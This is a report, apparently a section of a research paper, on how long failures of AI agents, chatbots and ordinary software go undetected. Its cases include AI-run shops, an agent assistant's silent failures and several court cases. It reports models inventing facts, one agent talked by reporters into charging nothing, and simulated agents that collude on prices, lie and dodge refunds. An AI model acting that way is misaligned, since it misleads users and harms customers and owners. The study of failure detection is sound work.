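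2. One note contained a malformed character copied from a web page. The program crashed while writing its request and sent only part of it.
3. The receiving program rejected the request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. The job's logging function wrote that message to the same output channel as the results, so the script saved it as if it were a finding from the notes.
5. The second model call received several such messages. It wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face.
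6. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

There was no such crisis. The most important repair was a single symbol that sent error messages to a separate channel.

Controlled tests suggest that this was not an isolated incident. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases. This happened mostly when nothing in the tool's response marked it as a failure, and the saved error messages also lacked such a marker. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Agents that received cut-off but plausible data gave a specific wrong answer in 38.3% of runs, whereas those refused permission to read a file reported the failure in 78.1%.

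### Sixty days without a backup

The failure that went unnoticed the longest, at 60 days, occurred in a scheduled script and involved no decision by a model. The script was supposed to copy data to an external drive, but the operating system denied it permission.

The operator considered six explanations: the drive's format, file ownership, access lists, interference from another program, locked snapshots and a loose connection. Over several weeks, the data ruled out each one. macOS's audit log finally showed the cause. By default, macOS denies programs started by the scheduler full access to the disk, and it had been denying the diagnostic tools as well. The tools returned empty results, which the operator's software recorded as normal because it could not distinguish denied access from a check that found nothing.

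By coincidence, the assistant had already suggested something close to the fix. A system alert had ended up in its chat history, and when the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with invented instructions to give the scheduler full disk access. The operator reasonably classed this as a fabrication, since the model had no evidence about the backup.

Several weeks of the 60 days count as attribution delay rather than detection delay, because someone who is testing explanations for a failure has already noticed it. The operator elsewhere calls the episode a 60-day investigation. The harm is also hard to date, because a missing backup has no effect until the original is lost. If the operator never needed the backup during those 60 days, this was a near miss.

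### Why nobody noticed sooner

Nearly every postmortem separates the trigger that starts a failure, the amplifier, which is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer that keeps people from seeing it. In the false news story, the malformed character was the trigger, the mixing of errors with results was the amplifier, and the fluent digest hid the failure from its reader. In the backup case, the blocked diagnostic tools were a concealer.

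Fixing only the trigger rarely works for long, because another odd character will eventually arrive. The operator corrected a missing line in one script, and two days later an automatic editing tool introduced the same mistake into eight scripts.

The operator estimates that silent failures took 10 to 100 times as long to detect as to repair. Many needed only a tiny fix once the cause was known, but there had been no monitoring where the failure occurred. Ordinary coding errors tended to show up at the next run. The failures that went undetected for long periods came from operating-system permissions, missing schedule entries and broken monitoring, none of which the tests covered. The estimated ratio is probably somewhat too high, because it counts weeks of diagnosis in the backup case as time undetected.

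| Failure | Silence | Model's part |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote notes in a control file | 13 hours | Chose the file |
| New daily job never ran | 48 hours | None while running |
| Notifications went to a placeholder number | 3 days | None |
| Monitoring program stopped | 7 days | None |
| Weekly review contained only leftover headings | Weeks | Its failed call left a gap that a script filled |
| Backup to external drive blocked | 60 days | None |

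The operator reports that failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, though the incidents also include a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed.

People reading the assistant's output caught about 70% of the silent failures by noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. The tests caught almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught at once would not have counted as silent. The operator reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would stop 13 from recurring.

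### How many failures were the model's doing

Only about four of the 22 incidents can be attributed to the model. In three, the model wrote something false: the Hugging Face crisis, the disk-access instructions, and an announcement that the user's project had been publicly released. The fourth fabrication, the weekly review, came from an ordinary script that presented leftover headings as content. The line-counting error could count as a fifth, since the model had left out a line, but a better program would have handled the omission.

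The other model-side incident is the only one described in which the agent's own action caused the failure. After dealing with an alert, the agent noted in a file called HEARTBEAT.md that the task was complete. It had apparently taken this for an ordinary notes file, but any text there switched on a mode in which the model answered with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention. Another program removed the code word before delivery, so the user's messages received no reply for 13 hours, even though every component worked as designed.

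This fits the agency reading well, because a harmless-looking step caused trouble only when something else used its result. But the failure went unnoticed for only a short time compared with others in this system. The three false texts are closer to chatbot failures, since a person read them and decided what to believe. The nightly job also ran on a fixed schedule, and the model did not choose the job's steps.

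The remaining 17 or 18 incidents look like ordinary faults in scripts, schedules and settings. Most of them could have happened on a computer running 40 scheduled jobs without any language model. But a language model may still have contributed to some of them, because the operator built the system with Claude's help. Wu writes that updating the schedule had depended on Claude Code running a command after each change. The job that never ran may therefore have been the result of the coding agent omitting that command, even though the assistant was not involved.

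An agent can also hide a fault it did not cause. *Taxi* (2026) describes a system that groups similar steps from many agent runs. In one production case, no single run looked broken, because the agent tried alternatives and often still finished its task. A conventional script would more likely have stopped with an error. In another case, the grouping showed that a cancelled access token had caused failures in many runs. People might otherwise have investigated those failures one by one.

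### How far to trust the postmortems

The 22 incidents come from one system, on one operating system, over eight weeks. The operator doesn't claim that the frequencies apply elsewhere and acknowledges that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive reader. Some failures probably go unnoticed for longer than the study recorded, because it could not include any that were still undetected when it ended.

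Claude also helped write the postmortems and the paper about them. It could have made the causes seem simpler than they were, or understated faults in code it had helped write. The postmortems and tests are public, so others can check the counts and dates, but no one can recover evidence that wasn't saved.

Nobody independent checked how the operator and Claude had classified the incidents. This matters more for the causes than for the total. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 incidents from public bug reports in which agents overspent their budgets. Two people agreed well on which reports described real incidents (a kappa of 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but kappa fell to 0.44 when they sorted the cases into eight mechanisms. A second reader of the assistant's postmortems might likewise accept most of the 22 incidents but move several to another class.

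### Detection times from other systems

Few other collections of postmortems from deployed agents give dates. The best comparison is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which covers three faults in its coding agent in 2026.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
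| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

These totals measure the time from each change to its repair, not the time it took to detect the problem. Users complained soon after the first change, and most of the 34 days passed while Anthropic tried clearer settings before reversing it. The second case is closer to a silent failure. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by staff had all missed the bug.

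Finding and confirming the cause took over a week, roughly half of the 15 or more days. It is unclear when the problem was detected, because complaints about the first change were already arriving and the two problems looked alike from outside. As with the assistant, users noticed a problem the tests had missed, and the fault was in the software around the model. But diagnosis took a larger share of the time than expected from the operator's ratio.

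*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined a much larger set of incidents, from Microsoft's records. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The study did not select for silent failures, so the assistant's dependence on human readers is probably not just a result of how its incidents were chosen. Part of the gap between the two kinds of service may come from immaturity, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. The data end in February 2024 and cover the services that host models, not agents.

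*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives a median detection time of 72 hours for 36 public incidents, but the incidents involve chatbots and older software as well as agents. The paper also defines silent failures at one point as those found weeks to months later. It classes 53% of the incidents as silent, so under that definition the median would have to be weeks or more, not 72 hours.

Some failures in long-running agents do get noticed. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) reports a fault that 580 offline tests had missed but that appeared on the first day of live timing measurements, when a step with a three-second limit took 11.3 seconds. In *Springdrift* (2026), an agent noticed that the previous day's activity data were missing and wrote a bug report with likely causes. In both cases, the system had a record of what failed, and something checked that record.

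*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that staff without engineering training had built for the legal department of an aerospace company. When someone asked how a failure would be detected and who would be alerted, nobody could answer.

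## Losses from many small decisions in AI-run shops

A business can detect slow failures by counting its money, even if nobody has planned how to monitor its software. This makes AI-run shops a good place to test the prediction by Chan and colleagues that low-stakes decisions can add up to a large, hard-to-trace harm. Since 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has let agents run vending machines, a shop and a café with real money.

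### A month of discounts at Anthropic

In spring 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic put a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month, an agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. People from Andon Labs filled the fridge. They also acted as the wholesaler, but the agent was not told this.

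Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the shop lost money. Claudius gave discount codes to employees who coaxed it, lowered prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were almost all of its customers. When tungsten cubes became a craze, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, although six cans sell online for $15. The missed $85 would not appear in the shop's accounts, because no sale took place.

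Customers quickly noticed several of these mistakes and told the agent, but the losses continued. When one customer questioned the employee discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after another customer pointed out that employees could take the same drink for free from a fridge beside the shop. Customers could only advise the agent, and the people who could have overruled it presumably wanted to see what it would do.

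The steepest fall in the shop's value was easier to date. It came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, which were to be sold for less than it had paid. So even in this shop, some of the damage came from a purchase that anyone watching the balance could have noticed.

### New tools and an AI boss

By December 2025 Claudius had two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on this second phase, lists many changes, including the replacement of the older model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for its stock and could collect payment before ordering. Its instructions required it to research a product's price and delivery time before giving a quote. A person still had to check each purchase.

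Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up the full price of an item, while a discount gave up only part of it. An owner who tracked only discounts would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. The business did start to make money, but Anthropic suspects this happened despite Cash's management.

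Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, and customers had begun to tire of asking for deals, so it is hard to say what stopped the losses. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. That would fit the explanation that the losses came from the agent's configuration rather than the model, but Anthropic never ran the old model with the new checks.

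One near miss from this phase could have caused a delayed loss. An engineer asked for a contract that fixed the price of onions for January, and Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price rose above that, the shop would have to pay the difference. At $0.80 a pound, it would have owed $60, months after a decision that looked harmless. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

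The shop seems to have kept improving. Lukas Petersson, chief executive of Andon Labs, said it was doing well after six months and doubted that people could now do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He has a commercial interest in that view.

### The Wall Street Journal's machine

In late 2025 Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try to break both the old and the new set-up in their newsroom. The agents started with $1,000 and, as Futurism reports, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. One journalist told Claudius that it was violating a company rule he had made up and demanded that it stop charging. Every price on the machine then dropped to zero, according to the newspaper's account, quoted by FlowingData.

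Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the machine went bankrupt after the reporters talked the agent into giving away all its stock. The size of the loss is less clear. A Slashdot headline from December 2025 put it at hundreds of dollars, while OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) gives more than $1,000 for trials in offices and newsrooms together. The OECD entry attributes the losses to manipulation by users. That is a fair description of the newsroom, but in the first phase Claudius had also lost money because it didn't look up what its goods cost.

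The reporters caused these losses on purpose, so nobody had to discover them. The zero prices also show how one decision can appear in the accounts as many small losses, since each item that later left the machine added a few dollars to the total.

### A shop and a café open to the public

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco. Its founders signed a three-year lease and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a credit card. By 23 April the shop had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken in $2,000 in sales, and rent was about $7,500 a month, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026). The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes shelves with four copies of a book about mushrooms, a great many candles and no price tags.

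Luna predicted a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders thought this was unlikely, and they were right. By mid-September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGATE article that Slashdot quotes. An owner who believed the forecast would have had a reason to ignore three months of losses.

Most of that $40,000 may have had little to do with Luna's choice of stock. Five months' rent at $7,500, under a lease the founders had signed, comes to $37,500. The shop also had to pay for goods, wages and the use of the model, which SFGATE reports cost far more than the shop took in. Rent and these other costs would add up to more than $40,000, so the published balance probably leaves some of them out. Without full accounts, outsiders can't work out how much the company lost on the candles.

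Some of Luna's small failures involved staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna dismissed them in August. Luna had written a lateness policy but had forgotten it, and acted only after a reminder. As with Claudius's discounts, having a rule did not reliably affect what the agent did next.

The Andon Café in Stockholm opened in mid-April, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. In the first week, Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove, according to Andon Labs, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. The baristas displayed its oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". By early May, the café had sold more than $5,700 of food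 and drink, but less than $5,000 of its original budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*.

The staff noticed these purchases when they arrived because they had to find somewhere to put them. But part of the cost may never have reached the café's accounts. According to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, one barista told the news agency AFP that Mona regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. If an employee pays, the café's balance looks better than it is until the café repays them.

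### How $1,260 can disappear without an alarm

If a shop's agent sells 40 sandwiches a day for $2.50 each, and each costs the shop $4.00, the shop loses $1.50 per sale. That comes to $60 a day, or $1,260 in three weeks. If the owner has set an alarm for any transaction that loses $50 or more, these sales would never trigger it, because each loses only $1.50.

The owner might not see the problem in the daily profit either. Suppose the shop's other goods earn $150 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $100. The sandwiches reduce the average to $90, so the shop still makes money on most days, and a $60 drop on any one day looks like ordinary variation.

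Averaging over more days makes the drop easier to see. If the days are independent, the uncertainty in an average over *n* days is $100/√*n*. The $60 drop first exceeds twice that uncertainty on day 12, when the uncertainty is about $29. By then the sandwiches have cost the shop $720, and the owner can detect the drop this way only if they already knew that $150 was normal.

Other checks work much sooner:

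| Check | First warning | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for any sale that loses $50 | Never | No limit |
| Average daily profit of the whole shop | About day 12 | $720 |
| $200 limit on total losses from sales below cost | Day 4, at the 134th sale | $201 |
| Running margin for each product | End of day 1 | $60 |
| Comparison of price with cost before a sale | Before the first sale | $0 |

The running margin is revenue minus cost, divided by revenue. On the first day, it is ($100 − $160) / $100, or −60%, so the loss is easy to see. It must be calculated separately for each product, because the profitable goods hide the loss in the shop's total. It must also include refunds and credits. Otherwise the agent could improve the figure as Seymour Cash did, by replacing discounts with them, even though they lose more money.

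The last check in the table takes the least work, but it needs an accurate cost for every item, which Claudius lacked in the first phase. Shops also sometimes sell goods below cost on purpose to attract customers, so an owner would have to allow exceptions. A limit on total losses is still useful, because it caps the damage from mistakes nobody anticipated.

These are old problems in retail, and a careless human manager could lose the same $1,260, but an agent like Claudius may be more willing to agree with almost everyone who asks. Customers who receive a discount have no reason to complain, so they are the people least likely to report the loss. Fowler learned about the egg purchase from a card alert, but a shop gets no such alert when it charges too little.

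### Losses that only a comparison can reveal

People sometimes lose money without any way to know that a better result was possible. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a week-long market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Without telling the participants, Anthropic also ran a parallel experiment in which it gave some people its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5.

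Sellers with the stronger model earned $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. The average deal was about $21.50, so both differences were more than a tenth of that. Participants did not clearly notice that the weaker agents had done worse for them.

This is better evidence of an unnoticed loss than anything in the shops, where people could see the candles and the eggs. Every deal was on record, and a participant could have read the whole negotiation without finding a mistake. Anthropic found the gap only because it had two groups to compare. Someone who hired a mediocre human negotiator could miss the same kind of loss, so the result doesn't show that such losses are harder to notice with agents than with people. But a company that uses one agent for thousands of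 purchases could pay slightly too much on all of them.

### Tracing a loss with no single moment

The sandwich loss is easy to trace once someone notices it, because the price history contains one wrong entry that the owner can date and correct. Detecting the loss takes up to 21 days, and tracing it to that entry takes perhaps a few minutes.

If the agent had instead negotiated a separate discount with each customer, it would have made 840 decisions over the three weeks, and reversing the first would recover $1.50. The convention for slow accumulation requires setting t0 at the earliest decision, but that date explains very little. Claudius's losses were partly of this kind. To explain them usefully, an investigator has to read a good number of conversations and find the tendency that runs through them.

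Much of the tracing was easy at Anthropic, although Chan and colleagues had expected this kind of difficulty in general. It was easy because one agent ran the shop, one pair of companies was responsible for it, and the conversations took place on Slack. Anthropic could count the discounts and show which purchase had lost the most money.

Anthropic was less sure why the agents behaved as they did. It suspects that training a model to be helpful makes it too generous as a shopkeeper, which is plausible, but the project did not test this. The company isn't entirely sure why some branded hats sold very cheaply. It also doesn't understand why Claudius insisted, over two days in the first phase, that it was a person in a blue blazer. In these cases, good records made it possible to identify the system and the decision, but not the cause.

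Responsibility is less clear at Andon Market. The shop's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. SFGATE's reporter thought that people still had to approve whatever Luna decided. Someone online had asked for logs that separate human decisions from the agent's, which would settle the matter, but the post gives examples instead, such as orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. The confessions at Replit and PocketOS showed that an agent's description of its own work is a poor substitute for a log.

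### What simulations add about longer runs

Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, lets researchers watch an agent for much longer than a month. In an early run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close its business, but the simulation kept charging a $2 daily fee. The agent noticed the missing money, mistook the fee for cybercrime, and reported it to the FBI, as Andon Labs' founders recall in Latent Space's *Reality*.

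That model is long out of date. Early models often broke down before the simulated year ended, and the founders say that current ones always finish it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version of the test, which adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, and averages the final balance over five runs. In a competitive test from August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a higher average final balance ($11,182) than GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Running out of money through generosity no longer seems to be the main danger for the best models.

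The competition suggests a different one. The agents coordinated prices by email, although GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut a minimum price it had proposed. The founders describe Claude models lying and avoiding refunds in other runs. A shop that refuses a $3 refund is $3 richer, so every check in the table above would show an improvement while customers lost money. Each customer would lose too little to investigate, and the owner would see only a healthy balance. These customers were simulated and nobody was harmed, but small losses to outsiders would be much harder to find than Claudius's, which fell on the companies watching it.

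### Joking customers and real businesses

The office experiments probably exaggerate how much an agent would lose in a public shop. Anthropic's employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they started using it, and the reporters had permission to ruin it, while ordinary customers mostly want to buy a drink. But a public shop has many more customers, and a trick that works can spread quickly among people who profit from it.

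The same experiments probably understate how long a loss would go unnoticed. Claudius worked in front of a company full of AI researchers who found its mistakes entertaining, and people still had to rescue the agents from awkward deals in the second phase. A shop owner who has one agent and doesn't read its conversations might not notice a loss until the accounts arrive. Wang and colleagues found incidents in which people stopped supervising an agent while it was still performing as expected, and an owner whose shop has made money for six months may be tempted to do the same.

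Andon Market and the café have real customers, but many come because an AI is in charge. New shops run by people often lose money too, and Andon Labs has not opened a similar boutique nearby with the same budget and a human manager for comparison. The losses therefore can't show how much worse an agent is than a person at running a shop.

One case comes from an ordinary business, Starbucks, though its AI inventory tool only counted stock and did not run anything. Starbucks stopped using the tool after nine months, Fortune (2026) reports. In February, about three months before the company confirmed that it had dropped the tool, Reuters cited people at Starbucks who said that the app often miscounted or mislabelled items. Employees could see the errors, such as bottles that the app had missed. Starbucks called the change an operational decision and gave no figure for any losses.

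In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a service that lets other people use its agents to run their businesses. Those businesses could have ordinary customers and owners who cannot afford to lose $40,000 on an experiment. Few of them are likely to publish their mistakes as openly as Anthropic did.

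## How late chatbot and conventional software failures were discovered

An OpenAI agent's access to Australia's Medicare portal went unnoticed for 54 days. Also in Australia, a consulting firm's report with invented sources stood for 49 days before the firm learned of the problem. The AI tools behind those errors had only produced text. An agent's delay is long only if comparable failures of chatbots and conventional software are discovered sooner. Court rulings and company records give most of the dates for a few of those failures.

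### A refund rule that did not exist

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt immediately booked a flight to Toronto, booked a return flight five days later, and asked for the refund on 17 November.

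British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ruled on the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The ruling describes an email exchange that lasted until February 2023. On 5 February, Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. On 8 February, 89 days after the chatbot gave the answer, an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words". Moffatt had probably learned of the real policy before sending the screenshot, so detection took at most 86 days.

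The dispute over responsibility took much longer to settle. Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The airline also argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 on 14 February 2024, just over a year after the employee's admission.

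The screenshot was probably decisive, because Air Canada's sales records would have shown only two ordinary full-price tickets. Other customers may have read the same answer, failed to get a refund and given up.

### Invented sources in court and in a government report

Language models sometimes cite court cases that do not exist, with plausible names and page numbers. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline. Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT* gives the main dates. The plaintiff's lawyers cited the invented cases on 1 March 2023, and Avianca's lawyers questioned them on 15 March. The judge could not find them either and demanded copies. On 25 April the plaintiff's lawyers filed excerpts from the invented decisions.

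Midpage's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* reports that the lawyers admitted ChatGPT was the source of their citations only after the judge ordered them to explain themselves. Detecting the problem took 14 days and tracing it to ChatGPT took more than 41, although the lawyer who had used ChatGPT could have explained the citations on the first day. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

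Fourteen days was fairly quick because the other side had lawyers looking for weaknesses. When nobody checks, an invented case can end up in the decision. Damien Charlotin's public database of rulings on AI-invented material recorded in May 2026 that Georgia's supreme court had thrown out a trial court's order in a case where both the prosecutor and the judge had relied on such material. Two weeks earlier, a Québec court had annulled an arbitrator's award that rested on authorities that did not exist. In both cases the error stood until a court reviewed the decision.

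*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that by October 2026 a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving invented material, 1,264 of them from that year. The tracker includes only material that somebody caught, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) explains why other errors may get through. Proving that a case does not exist can take a long search, and many people who represent themselves have no access to the commercial databases. If the case is real but the filing misstates what it decided, someone has to read the case to notice. The researchers also built an AI checker and ran it on briefs from before language models were in use. It found several citation errors, so lawyers' own mistakes can also go unnoticed for years.

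The Australian report had no opposing lawyers to check it. The government had hired the consulting firm Deloitte, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review the computer system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. The report was dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August, a journalist asked about sources that did not seem to exist, which an academic had spotted. One was a book attributed to a legal scholar who confirmed that she had never written it. Deloitte's letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) released, says that staff used AI tools to complete and format the citations shortly before issuing the report.

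The letter confirmed, 11 days after the journalist's question, that AI tools had caused the errors. Deloitte wrote that it had told its client, the employment department, the cause. In a letter released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the department replied that "at no point" had anyone told it this. Even when the facts are simple, the parties can disagree about when each of them learned the cause.

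Deloitte also changed its account of how it had checked the AI output. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In its apology of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings. CFO Dive reported that the government got back just over A$97,000.

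### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI noticed a fault in GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, much sooner. It began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

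OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Automatic tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version had liked it. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. Its early assessment of the cause, on 2 May, was that several changes had each looked helpful but had combined badly. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

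The delay was short in large part because so many people used ChatGPT. It had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a change in its tone drew a great many reactions in two days. A company with a few dozen customers might have waited much longer for the first complaint.

OpenAI had also detected only the model's behaviour, not what people did because of it. Someone who quit a job that weekend after ChatGPT praised the idea might not have regretted it until the summer. The rollback would have come too late for that person, who might never have connected the decision with a faulty update.

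### A claim of psychological harm

In July 2026 a California man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that a lack of safeguards allowed ChatGPT to drive him deeper into intense delusions when he told it about them, and to encourage him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

Even if every message survives, it is hard to tell when the harm in such a case began. The man already had delusions when he described them to ChatGPT, so the alleged harm is that they got worse, and that may not have started with any single message. Bipolar disorder can also cause delusions without a chatbot. To decide causation, a court would have to estimate how he would have fared without ChatGPT, given his illness, his treatment and whatever else was happening in his life, and it couldn't do that from the messages alone.

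In some other lawsuits, the chatbot user, who could best have explained what the conversations meant to them, has died. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a suit by a mother who alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. One organisation, Tech Justice Law (2026), filed three suits over a death and mental health harms. The number of suits is weak evidence about causation because the eight states coordinated their complaints, used the same lawyers and repeated long passages word for word.

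### An engineer on the wrong server

A database deletion by a person is a useful comparison for those by agents. On 31 January 2017, engineers at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, were repairing a standby database that had fallen behind the main one. The repair required an empty data folder, and at about 23:30 UTC one engineer deleted the folder on the main server, believing it was the standby. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the engineer noticed the mistake and stopped the command after a second or two, but about 300 GB of data was already gone.

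The engineer noticed sooner than Crane did at PocketOS, who took up to ten minutes, or Lemkin on Replit, who probably took some hours. Engineers who type a command are usually watching when it runs. The cause was also clearer because the engineer knew which server they had meant to wipe, while nobody could fully trust the two agents' explanations. This is one case, though, and people sometimes delete things without realising it.

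GitLab never recovered the last six hours of changes, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, while the users of both agents got their databases back. GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of data if an engineer hadn't happened to copy the database that afternoon for an unrelated test. It was offline for about 18 hours, less than the two days or so that PocketOS waited for its full data.

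GitLab needed that copy because its daily backups had been failing. The backup program was the wrong version for the database and stopped with an error each time. It sent warnings by email, but the receiving mail server rejected them, and nobody had the job of testing the backups. The engineers found out when they looked for a backup and the storage was empty. A database setting had also been far too high for almost a year before it caused trouble that night. Wu's assistant had a similar backup failure that lasted 60 days, but backups were already failing unnoticed before AI agents were in use.

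| Failure | Action delay | Detection delay | Attribution delay | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's refund rule | Same day | Probably at most 86 days | At least 3 days | Customer |
| Invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* | Almost none | 14 days | More than 41 days | Opposing lawyers |
| Deloitte's report | Probably days | At most 49 days | At most about 11 days after the press query | An academic |
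| GPT-4o update | Unclear | About 2 days after full release | About 5 days, provisionally | OpenAI, partly from user feedback |
| Alleged worsening of delusions | Disputed | Unclear | Disputed | Plaintiff |
| GitLab's deletion | Almost none | 1–2 seconds | None | The engineer |
| GitLab's failed backups | None until someone needed them | Found during the recovery | Soon afterwards | Engineers |

### Detection times for 36 incidents

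These cases are famous, so they may not be typical. Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulators' filings, company postmortems, research papers and the press. In 19 of them, no monitoring alert fired, and someone found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
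| Integration of the model with the program around it | 10 | 4 | 48 hours |
| Safety and compliance, including invented citations | 13 | 8 | 72 hours |
| Drift, when a model's behaviour changes unannounced | 4 | 2 | 120 hours |
| Evaluation, when the tests themselves mislead | 5 | 5 | 720 hours |

The order is plausible because a monitoring program can count the errors an overloaded server returns, while a misleading test returns a good score. The exact figures are much less certain, because with four or five incidents in a class, one different case could move the median by days. The sample also leans towards severe failures, since courts and regulators rarely deal with small ones.

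Bajaj labelled every incident alone. A second person classified 20 of them by type of failure and agreed with Bajaj on all 20. Bajaj discloses that this person wrote one of the cited papers. More importantly, nobody independently checked which incidents were silent or how many hours each took to detect. Another 14 incidents in the dataset are composites that Bajaj built from patterns in companies' failures, and the percentages for public incidents rightly leave them out.

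The paper also contains errors. It claims a difference of six orders of magnitude between the fastest and slowest types, but 720 hours is only 360 times as long as 2 hours. Its reference for the Air Canada ruling has the wrong file number. Another reference gives the identifying number of a paper by Wu (2026), *When Errors Become Narratives*, with a different title and authors. The detection times may still be right, but they need checking before anyone relies on them.

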